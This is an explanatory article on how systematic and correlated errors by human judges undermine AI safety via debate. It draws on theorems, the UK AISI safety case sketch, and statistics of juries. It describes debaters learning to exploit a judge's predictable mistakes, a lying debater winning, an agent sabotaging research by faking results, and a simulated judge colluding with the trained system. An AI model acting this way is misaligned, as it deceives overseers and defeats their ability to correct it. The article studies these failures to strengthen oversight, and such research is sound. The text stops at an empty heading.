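# Systematic and correlated errors of human judges in AI safety via debate

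## Debate, its judge, and the difference between bias and noise

AI safety via debate is a method for training and overseeing AI systems. Two systems argue opposing sides of a question, a judge picks the winner, and the winner receives the reward. The method belongs to scalable oversight, the field that studies how people can supervise systems that know more or reason better than they do. The judge only has to recognise which debater has the better argument, and does not need to know the answer beforehand.

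The judge's accuracy matters a great deal because the debaters learn only from the verdicts. Occasional mistakes make that training signal slightly noisy, but if the judge makes the same mistake every time, the debaters consistently learn the wrong thing.

### The game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game between two debaters, usually named Alice and Bob. Both see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides who wins, under an instruction such as "reward whoever told you the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries only to raise its own chance of winning. During training, nobody assigns either debater a false answer to defend, and both may give the same answer. Experimenters do sometimes assign one debater to lie, to see whether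 the liar can win.

This reward has no term for truth. The link to truth is what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that holds, honesty is the winning strategy and training should find it. They treat the claim as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. Later theoretical work, such as *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), formalizes debate as a game with provable guarantees, but the informal version is enough to show the judge's role.

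"AI safety via debate" illustrates this with a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that the expedited service takes two weeks, Alice has no answer, and Bali wins. A judge who stopped listening after the passport objection would have chosen Alaska. The debaters never discussed the beaches, the hotels or the length of the flight. But strong debaters choose the line of argument that helps them most, so the single line they argue is evidence about all the lines they didn't pursue.

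A mathematical example shows how much debate can reduce the judge's work. Alice claims to know how many primes there are below 2^20 (about a million), and she must also give the count for each half of the range. If her total is false and the halves add up to it, at least one half has a false count, and Bob points to it. They repeat this with that half, and after twenty halvings the range holds a single number. The judge only has to check the addition at each step and whether the final number is prime, though the judge could never have counted all the primes unaided.

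The small question at the end of such a chain is called a leaf question. Everything above it depends on the judge's answer, so a wrong answer can flip the result.

People are slow and expensive judges, so Irving and colleagues expect that a model trained to predict human verdicts will judge most debates. "Judge" refers to both the person and the model. A model that predicts the person's verdicts accurately reproduces their mistakes as well as their good judgment.

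### The oracle and the machine

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, introduced more exact terms for this picture in a 2025 safety case sketch, which outlines the argument a developer would need to make before relying on a system trained by debate. The verifier machine, M, is a computation over the full tree behind a debate. It breaks every claim into subclaims in every possible way, breaks those down again until it reaches the maximum depth, and has a judge answer at each leaf. Running M would take far too much computation, so debate follows only one path through the tree and should produce the same output.

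M contains the human oracle, H, which is the formal model of the judge. A companion post from UK AISI, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, defines H as a function that takes a question and returns a probability distribution over answers. H returns a distribution because a person asked the same question twice may answer differently. M can query H any number of times but has no independent access to the truth.

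A debate can fail because the shortcut does not match M, or because M itself, fed by H, produces a false answer. Better debaters and better training help with a mismatch, but not with false answers from M, which even a debate that matches M perfectly will reproduce.

### A flagged transaction

Suppose one in 100 of a bank's transactions is fraudulent, and the bank's fraud detector flags 90% of the fraudulent transactions and 9% of the honest ones. If the detector flags a transaction, how likely is that transaction to be fraudulent?

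It is easiest to count. Out of 10,000 transactions, 100 are fraudulent, and the detector flags 90 of them. The other 9,900 are honest, and the detector flags 891 of those. That makes 981 flags, of which 90 are correct, or about 9%. Bayes' rule gives the same figure:

P(fraud | flag) = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.99) = 0.0090 / 0.0981 ≈ 0.092

The flag is evidence of fraud because it is ten times as likely for a fraudulent transaction as for an honest one, and it raises the chance of fraud from 1% to about 9%. But honest transactions are so much more common that they still account for most of the flags.

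Answering about 90% means confusing the chance that a fraud is flagged with the chance that a flagged case is a fraud. Psychologists call this tempting mistake base-rate neglect because it ignores how rare fraud is.

Suppose the bank uses a debate to decide whether to immediately freeze the account behind every flagged transaction. Alice argues that it should, claiming that nearly all flagged transactions are fraudulent. Bob argues that it should not, because about ten in eleven of the affected customers have done nothing wrong. The debate narrows to the leaf question of what share of flagged transactions is fraudulent. If the judge answers 90%, Alice wins with a false claim.

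Bob can lay out the 10,000 transactions and invite the judge to count. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, mention that putting questions in terms of frequencies may reduce known biases. But the judge may still not follow Bob, because Alice opened with something the judge already believed. Irving and colleagues worried about this situation in 2018 and called the problem belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already thinks.

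### Random and systematic error

Two judges can get the fraud question wrong in different ways. One understands the calculation but does it in her head, and on separate occasions answers 7%, 12%, 8% and 10%. Her errors are random: they vary from one answer to the next and tend to cancel when someone combines independent answers. The other neglects the base rate and answers 88%, 90%, 91% and 90%. His error is systematic: he makes it consistently on this kind of question, so asking him again produces nearly the same wrong answer. His answers vary less than hers, so anyone who judged by consistency alone would prefer him.

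Random error spreads H's answers around the right one, while systematic error centres them somewhere else. For example, the correct answer to the yes-or-no question of whether most flagged transactions are fraudulent might be "no". If H answers "no" with probability 0.7, a single answer is wrong three times in ten, but the majority of many independent answers will almost surely be right. If H answers "no" with probability 0.2, the majority will almost surely be wrong.

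According to UK AISI's companion post, M has to draw enough samples from H to overcome noise, but it has to ask different questions to get around a systematic error. For example, M might ask the judge how many of 9,900 honest transactions the detector flags, and then whether 891 is more than 90. A judge who gets the original question wrong may well answer both of these correctly.

This is why noise gets less attention in the literature on debate. According to UK AISI's safety case sketch, random errors should average out over the course of training, which leaves systematic error as the main concern. Irving and colleagues had already remarked in passing in the 2018 paper that a model trained directly on human answers cannot improve on them except by removing unsystematic errors. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* does list noisy oversight as a difficulty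 in its own right on problems where even experts disagree. But more data can compensate for noise, though every extra sample takes somebody's time.

### Persistent, shared, predictable

Discussions of biased judges often conflate three properties of an error: it persists when the same judge answers again, other judges share it, and the debaters can predict it. Base-rate neglect can easily have all three, so it illustrates the danger well but does little to show how the properties differ.

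An error can persist in one judge without being shared by others. A judge who wrongly believes that "flagged" means "confirmed by an investigator" will get the fraud question wrong today and again next month, however many times he is asked, even if no other judge shares his belief. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda lists idiosyncratic priors, limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the sources of systematic error in human supervision. At least the idiosyncratic priors are, almost by definition, private to one judge, so a second judge is a real check on them.

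Many judges can also share an error that doesn't last. The morning after a big fraud story, a whole panel may overestimate the chance that a flagged transaction is criminal, but a week later they may answer sensibly. This is a correlated error, one that several judges, or several answers, tend to make together. Agreement among the judges is then weaker evidence than it seems. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that human reviewers of AI-generated safety research share systematic biases, so anyone who combines their conclusions as if they were independent will be overconfident.

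The formal model blurs this distinction a little, because in UK AISI's sketch the human judgement behind H may be an average over several judges or a sample from them. If one person misreads "flagged" in a way others don't, that is a systematic error when H always means asking that person, but noise when H means asking someone drawn at random from a large pool. With a pool, only errors common to much of it remain systematic. The amount of systematic error in H therefore depends partly on whose judgement the designers choose to use.

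Whether a judge's errors are predictable depends on the debaters as well as the judge. In Anthropic's formulation, R is the reward the overseer gives and R* is the reward a faultless overseer would give. If a model can accurately predict R − R*, training on R may teach it to exploit that difference, much as a student with a less intelligent teacher learns to write what the teacher marks as correct while knowing that it is flawed. A debater cannot exploit a random error in the same way, because it does not know when the error will occur. But it may still learn that long, tangled transcripts make errors more frequent, which would let it predict the error rate without predicting individual errors.

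The small experiment in the 2018 paper shows that errors can look random and still be repeatable. The judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six revealed pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image, claimed different digits and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. With pixels picked at random, the judge was right 59.4% of the time, and its errors were scattered fairly evenly across the digits. With an honest debater against a liar who had to commit to a lie in advance, accuracy rose to 88.9%, but the lies that still succeeded clustered on the digits 8 and 9. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9, which Irving and colleagues attributed to a rule that let debaters reveal only nonzero pixels. The classifier was a fixed function throughout, so even the errors that looked like noise under random pixels were repeatable. The debaters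 could query the judge as they searched for moves, and in this way they found errors that a liar could use.

Predicting the judge's mistakes can also help the honest debater, who can mention the count of 10,000 before Alice finishes her opening if they expect the judge to neglect the base rate. If they don't foresee the mistake, they may lose because of it. Irving and Askell report an informal debate on theoretical computer science in which a lay judge misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking and never corrected the misunderstanding.

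### Where the concern comes from

The 2018 paper raised belief bias as a concern and guessed that debate works above some threshold of judging ability. A year later, Irving and Askell devoted a paper to the human side of debate. They described debate as an amplifier. If a judge is biased but willing to adjust when the bias is pointed out, the debates may end up less biased than the judge. But if the judge gladly accepts whatever confirms the bias, the debaters may end up supplying it, and the best-trained debater could be quite malicious. Irving and Askell did not know which side of the threshold people fall on, and they offered the threshold itself only as an intuition.

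In 2025 two research groups made the problem central to their plans. Good human input is a key assumption in UK AISI's sketch, and UK AISI expects it to be among the hardest parts of the case to establish. Anthropic's agenda covers scalable oversight in general, and Anthropic considers systematic errors that a model is smart enough to exploit the most challenging scenario for it. The agenda includes debate among the techniques that researchers might test against deliberately planted errors. In the companion post, UK AISI reads both documents as pointing to systematic human error as a weak point for debate.

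Researchers have since raised the same worry about human oversight beyond debate. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list biased and context-sensitive judgement among five bottlenecks in human supervision. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, treat evaluators' biases as a source of systematic error in oversight protocols generally. Winning by exploiting a weakness of the judge instead of by being right is now called judge hacking. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses the term, but found that debate made human judges more accurate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), however, most judges sided with the biased debater and very few noticed any bias.

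## What the guarantees of debate assume about the judge

Every theorem about debate contains some version of the human oracle, H. The theorems show that debaters can reduce a hard question to one H can answer, but not that H's answers are true.

### A judge chosen to fit the problem

In 2018, Irving and colleagues compared debate with complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time or memory they require. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm H that reads a statement and returns "true" or "false" in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the statement's length. They gave the debaters unlimited computing power.

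On its own, H can settle the problems in the class P. If a single system proposes an answer x and H checks it, they can settle the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check even when they are hard to find. An opponent raises the level again. Alice now wins on a question q only if she has some x that survives every possible reply y:

∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = true

Each further round adds another "there is" or "for all". If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with optimal play reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. PSPACE includes perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go and simulating a physical process for exponentially many steps. Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy and don't expect practical machine learning to reach PSPACE.

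"AI safety via debate" proves that for any problem in PSPACE, "we can choose" a polynomial-time judge H so that optimal play solves the problem. H is chosen in the proof to suit the problem, so it is correct by construction. Designers who use human judges largely have to accept the judgment those people already have.

In the prime-counting debate, a single wrong leaf answer out of 128 can make honesty a losing strategy, even though optimal play works exactly as the theorem describes. Suppose the judge is right about every number below 128 except 91, which he mistakes for a prime (it is 7 × 13). There are 31 primes in the range. Alice claims 32, and adds one to her count for every smaller range that contains 91, so her sums always add up. Bob loses if he challenges a range without 91, because her count there is correct. He also loses if he follows 91 down through seven halvings until it stands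 alone, because the judge agrees with Alice that it is prime. If she had answered 31, Bob could have taken the same path and won, because she would have had to say that the last range contains no primes, so 32 is the only answer that wins.

### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, addresses the fact that people can answer the same question differently each time and that an honest debater has limited computing power. In its model, the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power, and the judge does far less work than either debater.

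In this model, M is a set of instructions, possibly in ordinary language, that queries H as a black box. In the stochastic version, every answer from H is an independent random draw, with a fixed probability of "yes" for each question. The debaters can also query H, but they do this by predicting what people would say, so only the judge's queries take human time.

If H always gives the same answer to the same question, Alice writes out the whole computation, Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. Noise in H's answers makes a false computation harder to catch, because Alice could misstate each of H's probabilities by about 1/T in a computation of T steps. Each misstatement would be too small to notice, but together they could change the final answer.

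The theorem therefore requires M to be K-Lipschitz at H, which limits how far small changes in the oracle can move the result. For every question x and every alternative oracle H′,

|P[M(H) says yes to x] − P[M(H′) says yes to x]| < K · max over z of |P[H(z) = yes] − P[H′(z) = yes]|

The condition requires that if H′ differs from H by at most one percentage point on every question z, the final probability changes by less than K percentage points. Every computation of T steps satisfies this with K of order T, but the protocol saves work only if K is much smaller than the square root of T. Ideally, K doesn't grow with T.

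At each step the debate then runs as follows:

1. Alice states a probability p that H would say yes.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two and keep the fractional part, and the answer at this step is "yes" if the result is no greater than p. Neither can rig the draw if the other's number is truly random.
3. Bob may stop the debate here and object to p. The judge then puts the question to H many times and compares the share of yeses with p. Alice wins if the two are close enough, and otherwise Bob wins.
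4. If Bob never objects, the answer at the last step is the verdict.

The judge draws 192 · d² · ln 100 samples, where d is 150K rounded up, and allows a gap of 1/(4d). For K = 1, that means about 20 million answers to one question and an allowed gap of 1/600. The number of samples doesn't depend on T, which is all the theorem requires, and the constants were chosen to make the proof work. But a constant number of human judgements can still be impractically large.

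The computational requirements are as follows, where O(·) leaves out constant factors, S is the memory M uses, and l is the query length. Cross-examination lets the judge question separate copies of a debater and read only parts of the transcript.

| Setting | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Queries to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers | O(T log T) | O(S log T) | O(1) |
| Fixed answers, cross-examination | O(T log T) | O(l log T) | O(1) |
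| Random answers, cross-examination | O(K²T log T) | O(K² + l log T) | O(K²) |

When the answers are random, the guarantee is also probabilistic. If M(H) says yes more than two-thirds of the time, an honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5, whatever Bob does. If M(H) says yes less than a third of the time, an honest Bob limits Alice's probability of winning to at most 2/5. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result widens the gap between these two probabilities.

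### A valid theorem and an unsafe conclusion

The judge can sample H repeatedly to learn its usual answer. In one of the paper's examples, M reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn and must leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw. Alice claims that a person would see such a flaw in a particular study with probability 3/4. If Bob objects, the judge asks human raters, and Alice wins if about three-quarters of them see the flaw.

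Now suppose the study is flawed because the weakest students dropped out before the exam, but only one rater in ten notices. Alice wins by saying 10%, which counts as honest in this protocol because it reports H accurately, and the study goes into the review. If she said 90% because the flaw is plainly there, she would lose.

The proof's only standard of correctness is whether M(H) answers yes to a question, so a bias in H changes which answers count as correct but doesn't invalidate the proof. The conference version of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* gives the aim as models that "make decisions that actual humans would agree with", and the theorem delivers that. After training, the developers no longer ask people and trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects. If Bob has learned to predict H, he has no reason to object to a false claim that H would accept.

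The Lipschitz condition offers a little protection against bias. Let H* be a faultless judge, and suppose that M satisfies the condition at H* with K = 1. If M(H*) gives the correct answer more than two-thirds of the time, and H is off by at most ten percentage points on every question, then M(H) still gives the correct answer more than 56% of the time. But the bound depends on the largest deviation on any question, so a severe bias on one question can remove the protection that holds when the bias is slight on all of them. When asked whether most flagged transactions are fraudulent, a faultless judge always says no, while the judge who neglects the base rate says no one time in five. The deviation is then at least 80 points, and the bound no longer rules out a wrong result.

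The theorem extends to the case where Alice also proposes the solution, such as a plan for the caffeine review, and argues that it is sound. H's bias is a bigger problem here. When the true answer to a question is no, M(H) would have to reject every plan she could offer, and a single bad plan that appeals to this bias is enough to change the answer to yes.

The paper doesn't claim that people are reliable. It lists as open problems whether debate can still work when the oracle errs on an arbitrary but limited set of queries, or on a randomly selected set.

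### Two questions

For any debate, UK AISI therefore asks whether M(H) is safe and whether the debate reproduces M(H)'s answers, but the theorems address only the second question.

The safety of M(H) depends on both people and how the designers build M. The designers decide whether M uses counterarguments, when it consults H and how the judges are trained. If the judge believes 91 is prime, M fails when it relies on his answer to "Is 91 prime?". A better M would let Bob name the factors 7 and 13 and have the judge multiply them, so that the verdict wouldn't depend on the judge's mistaken belief about 91.

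UK AISI expects designers to start with a less robust machine N, which would be safe if H made no errors or only random ones. The designers then have to turn N into a suitable M or change the debate protocol. Either way, they need some assumption about how often H is wrong, such as an error bound, which no proof about the debaters can supply.

### Human error in the safety case

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, apply both questions to a specific system. An AI agent does AI research in a company's offline datacentre. It works for perhaps twelve hours, sends out something like a research paper, and then the company resets the datacentre. The danger they consider in most detail is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results. To call the agent safe, the company has to defend four claims:

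- Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could gain much by playing differently.
- At any such equilibrium the system makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
- Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate from drifting past a slightly higher level, ε.
- With an error rate of ε, the system can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

Human error mainly affects the claim about mistakes at equilibrium. To support this claim, the company needs the system's outputs to match those of M, up to small perturbations, and needs those outputs to be true for most tasks. The match can fail if Alice uses an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate. The sketch relies on the protocol from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) to prevent this.

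For M to be true, the people behind H must have bounded systematic error relative to reality, and the model that simulates them must have bounded systematic error relative to the people. Buhl and colleagues suggest using trial debates to gather evidence about the people's error. In mathematics, the company can compare verdicts with known answers, though good judgement there may not carry over to questions without known answers. On those questions, the company can look for familiar biases but may miss unfamiliar ones. Nobody has worked out how low the error has to be. The main fear about the simulated judge is that it deliberately misrepresents human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the system in training.

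M can also go wrong when every leaf answer is right. Alice could use "flagged" to mean "the detector raised an alert" in one subclaim and "an investigator confirmed the fraud" in another. If each judge sees only one leaf, each may correctly approve his leaf even though the conclusion is false. Cross-examination penalizes such inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate does not.

The sketch also requires evidence that the debaters haven't avoided high-reward strategies. Buhl and colleagues point out that this evidence is much less useful when the reward is faulty. If H reliably rewards a certain falsehood, a debater that has explored thoroughly is more likely to have found it.

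### What an error rate permits

The sketch tolerates some mistakes because it assumes a low-stakes setting, where a few bad decisions can do only limited damage. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can cost, k the delay before retraining and T now the number of decisions. With a perfect training signal, the total loss compared with an aligned system grows no faster than ρk√T. Buhl and colleagues suggest that with an error rate of ε′ the bound becomes

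O(ρk√T + ρε′T)

When both terms are divided by T, the first shrinks towards zero as the system keeps learning, while the second stays at ρε′. Continued training corrects the debaters when they drift, but it moves them towards whatever H rewards. So the judge's systematic errors can keep causing the same loss per decision for as long as the system runs.

Buhl and colleagues treat each remaining error as if the agent had chosen it to do as much damage as possible. They then argue that successful sabotage would take Z bad actions, more than the agent can fit into one run. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, the average error rate, ε, is 1%, and Z is 50. If errors occur independently, a run contains about ten of them and virtually never fifty. But suppose one run in ten raises 100 questions of a kind that the judge always gets wrong, and the other runs raise none. The average error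 rate is still 1%, but one run in ten has twice as many errors as sabotage requires. The company would therefore need to know how the errors cluster as well as ε.

Buhl and colleagues accept that the argument fails in high-stakes settings, where one or a few errors can cause great harm. A low error rate is no longer enough, and the company can't rely on retraining to correct mistakes after they happen. They hope to apply similar training to candidate actions before the system carries them out. They also find it plausible that people make fewer errors where errors matter most, but they offer no evidence for this, which makes it a weak basis for a high-stakes deployment.

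*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for departing from the practice of older safety-critical industries, where engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The criticism seems fair when applied to the judge, because Buhl and colleagues require good human input on the questions that people actually judge in the debates, and those questions change as the debaters improve. A company that tested its judges only once, before deployment, would soon be relying on results from a different set of questions.

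### How little the judge has to inspect

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define Debate Query Complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly. They find that a judge can decide every problem in PSPACE/poly, a slight extension of PSPACE, by inspecting a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

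Their method again has Alice write out the whole computation, represented as a circuit of s gates that each combine two bits into one. She states the value at every gate, and Bob names a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's message, which takes log₂ s bits, and then three more bits for that gate's value and its two inputs, so the total is log₂ s + 3. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the number at around 20 queries for an input of a million bits. By their formula, a circuit with a trillion gates would need only about 43.

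The judge uses most of those bits only to find where to look. The judge then has to decide whether one bit follows from two others, and hardly anyone would get that systematically wrong. But the proof assumes a deterministic judge who applies the rule correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider a randomised judge, who must be right at least two-thirds of the time on every valid transcript, so a judge who is always wrong on a particular one doesn't qualify. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how the count would change if the judge also had to consult human values.

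Doubly-efficient debate with fixed answers already has the same structure, except that the disputed step may be a matter of human judgement, such as whether a study has a clear flaw. Resting the verdict on one such step is an advantage when the judge's errors are random. Suppose an argument has a million of these steps and the judge errs at random 5% of the time. Running M in full would produce about 50,000 wrong answers. The debate needs only one answer, which has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the judge can lower that chance by answering again.

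Systematic error reverses this. Suppose the judge reliably misjudges a share ε of the steps, scattered independently through an argument of s steps. The chance that the argument contains no such step is

(1 − ε)^s ≈ e^(−εs)

In an argument of a million steps, a judge who is wrong on one step in 10,000 would misjudge about 100 steps, and the chance of misjudging none is practically zero. Even a judge who is wrong on one step in a million would misjudge at least one step in 63% of such arguments. Bob can defeat an honest Alice by pointing to any correct step that the judge will reject. A dishonest Alice has a harder task, since she needs a false step that the judge will accept and that also changes the final answer.

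Real errors are unlikely to be spread so evenly. If they cluster around certain topics, more arguments will be free of errors than the formula predicts. But Alice often chooses which argument to make, and she can choose one that involves those topics.

A developer who needs only one human answer per debate can put more effort into getting a good one, perhaps by giving several specialists a week to think. That should prevent mistakes caused by haste or unfamiliarity with the subject. But if everyone in their field overlooks students who drop out before the exam, the specialists will approve the caffeine study too.

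## Why repeated queries and averaging leave a shared error in place

Asking an unreliable judge again, or asking more people, removes random error but leaves systematic error in place. A short calculation shows how soon further answers stop helping.

### Averaging one judge's answers

Suppose a judge estimates a number whose true value is θ. Each answer equals θ + b + e, where b is a bias that stays the same every time and e is noise with a mean of zero and a variance of σ². The average of n answers is then off by b plus the average of n noise terms. Squaring that error gives b², a cross term whose mean is zero, and the square of the average noise. If the noise terms are independent, the average noise has variance σ²/n, so

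mean squared error = b² + σ²/n

Further answers shrink the second term and leave the first alone.

In the fraud question, the true share is about 9.2%. The judge with random errors has almost no bias and a variance of about 5, in squared percentage points. A single answer from her has a mean squared error of about 5, and the average of a hundred answers has one of about 0.05. The judge who neglects the base rate has a bias of about 81 points and a variance of only 1.6. A single answer from him has a mean squared error near 6,500, and averaging a hundred answers lowers it by less than 2.

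Most judges have both a bias and some random error. With a bias b of 5 points and a standard deviation σ of 10, the mean squared error is 125 for one answer, 50 for the average of four and 26 for the average of a hundred, and it never falls below 25. Once the number of answers n passes σ²/b², here four, the bias accounts for most of the remaining error, and further answers reduce the error very little.

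Repeated queries make the average look more trustworthy. If an analyst took a hundred answers from the judge who neglects the base rate and computed the usual 95% confidence interval, it would be something like 89.5% to 90%. The interval measures how much the judge's average might change if the analyst asked him another hundred times, not how far that average is from the correct answer of 9.2%.

### Judges who err together

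Asking different people turns each judge's private mistakes into noise, which averages out. The trouble comes from mistakes that the judges share.

Let every judge's error have variance σ², and let the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The variance of the average contains n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², all divided by n²:

variance of the average = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

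As n grows, this tends to ρσ² instead of zero. Any bias common to all the judges adds b² on top. An average of independent answers would have variance σ²/n, so setting the two expressions equal shows how many independent answers the panel is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For any positive ρ, this is never more than 1/ρ. Even a modest correlation limits the value of a large panel:

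| Correlation between errors | 5 judges are worth | 25 judges are worth | 100 judges are worth | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.8 | 20.2 | 50.3 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 7.4 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

A shared mistake can appear in these formulas as b or as ρ, depending on what one averages over. On a single question, a mistake that every judge makes is a bias. Over a large set of questions, the same judges may share a mistake on some and all be right on the rest, so their mistakes are correlated. Likewise, if one judge answers each question several times and always fails on the same fifth of the questions, he has a bias on each of those questions, and his repeated answers are perfectly correlated over the whole set.

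### Majority votes

Many leaf questions have yes-or-no answers, so the judges vote instead of averaging their answers. Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) applies when an odd number of judges vote independently and each is right with the same probability p. If p is above one half, the majority is right more often than any single judge, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of judges grows. If p is below one half, that chance approaches zero.

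Five independent judges who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority 94.2% of the time. The calculation adds the chances that exactly three, four or five of them are right:

10(0.8)³(0.2)² + 5(0.8)⁴(0.2) + (0.8)⁵ = 0.942

Now suppose all five judges fail on the same fifth of the questions and are right on the others. Each judge is still right 80% of the time, but the votes are always unanimous, so the majority is also right 80% of the time, and adding more judges who fail on the same questions doesn't change that. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, independent errors make the majority less accurate than a single judge. A majority of five is then right 31.7% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2%.

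A judge's overall accuracy therefore poorly predicts the result of a majority vote, which depends on how accuracy varies from question to question. The majority of a large enough random sample from a pool of judges will be right on questions that more than half the pool gets right, and wrong on questions that less than half gets right.

Suppose each judge is right 95% of the time on 60% of the questions and 45% of the time on the rest. A single judge is then right 75% of the time overall. A majority of five is right 76% of the time, because it gains more on the easy questions than it loses on the hard ones. But a majority of 101 is right only about 66% of the time, and accuracy approaches 60% as panels grow larger still. A designer who tested panels of five and found a small improvement would be wrong to expect an improvement from panels of a hundred.

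The political scientist Krishna Ladha extended Condorcet's theorem to correlated votes in 1992. He showed that a majority can still be right more often than its average member if the average correlation between votes is low enough. This supports using panels whose members have different blind spots, but applying the result requires knowing how large the correlation is.

### Correlation in juries of language models

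Experimenters can measure the correlation in language models fairly easily, because they can ask the same model the same question as often as they like. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) built juries from repeated samples of one model, at a setting that lets its answers vary. Each juror picked the better of two responses, and the majority decided. One test set was LLMBar, which contains 419 pairs of responses designed to mislead judges.

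The estimate of ρ is an intra-class correlation, the share of the variation in right and wrong votes that lies between questions rather than between votes on the same question. It was between 0.944 and 0.972 for the Qwen3 models and between 0.664 and 0.706 for the MiniMax models. By the formula above, five Qwen3 votes are equivalent to fewer than 1.1 independent votes, and five MiniMax votes to about 1.3 or 1.4. When a Qwen3 judge was wrong on a pair, its next sample was nearly always wrong too.

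The smallest Qwen3 model shows most clearly that repeated votes leave a shared error in place. It was right on 46.3% of the LLMBar pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. If the votes had been independent, a majority of five would have been right on about 43%. The gain from one vote to five was eight pairs out of 419, which could easily be chance.

Yang and colleagues compared two ways of predicting a jury's accuracy. One assumes independent votes. The other, a beta-binomial model, gives each question its own probability that a vote on it will be right. It draws these probabilities from a beta distribution with mean p, the accuracy of a single judge, and parameters

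α = ps, β = (1 − p)s, where s = 1/ρ − 1

A high ρ pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1, so on most questions the judge is either nearly always right or nearly always wrong. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, a jury of five has an accuracy of 82.1% in the model, compared with 94.2% if errors were independent. Even a very large jury doesn't get much above 83%.

In the experiment, the independent prediction missed the observed accuracy by a median of 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 9.3 points on PandaLM, a broader set of comparisons. The corrected prediction missed by a median of 0.8 and 0.4 points, and always by less than 2. Yang and colleagues estimated ρ from the juries' own votes, so the close fit shows that a single number describes the dependence well, but not that it can forecast how a new jury will do on new questions.

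The correlation may be lower in other settings. LLMBar contains pairs on which a superficial reading tends to favour the worse response, so it probably overstates how often judges fail together on everyday questions. Wrong benchmark labels also raise the measured correlation, because every competent juror is counted as making the same mistake. But neither effect is enough to explain values above 0.9, and debate judges should expect questions designed to mislead them. Juries that combined different models also performed worse than they would have if their errors were independent, at least when all the jurors received the same prompt.

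### Prover-estimator debate

A debate protocol can depend on independent evidence even if it doesn't use a panel of judges. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes such a protocol to deal with obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither debater can find.

In the paper's example, Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is in fact the product of two primes. She divides the range of possible factors into many intervals and claims, for each one, that it contains no factor. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, but finding a factor would take far too long, so he can't tell which of Alice's claims is false. In ordinary debate he has to choose one to attack, and he will almost certainly choose a true one and lose.

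Prover-estimator debate changes Bob's job. Alice, the prover, still breaks the problem down, but Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true:

1. Alice answers the main question, and Bob states how likely he thinks a "yes" is.
2. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims. Bob gives each one a probability, which may depend on the answers to the subclaims before it.
3. The protocol draws answers to the subclaims at random from Bob's probabilities and works out what they imply for the main claim. If his new numbers are inconsistent with his earlier one, Alice earns a reward, but only if she correctly predicted whether he had been too high or too low.
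4. Alice picks one subclaim on which she thinks Bob is wrong, and the two repeat the process with that subclaim.
5. At the end of the chain, the judge answers the leaf question, and the reward depends on how far Bob's probability was from the judge's answer.

If Alice has a hundred intervals and exactly one contains a hidden factor, Bob can give each of her claims a probability of 99%. Any claim she picks is most likely true, and his probability is then off by only one percentage point. Because his probabilities can depend on earlier answers, he can also express that exactly one claim is false, which correctly makes the main claim false. Alice therefore gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw where neither of them can find it.

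The stakes rise from round to round so that a debater who catches a lie late recovers everything lost earlier. With the tolerance δ, defined below, set at 0.1, each round is worth 80 times the previous one. Three rounds later, in the final round, the stake is 512,000 times as large, and the judge's answer settles that round. If the judge reliably rejects a true leaf claim, an honest Alice loses the round with the largest stake.

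### What stability requires

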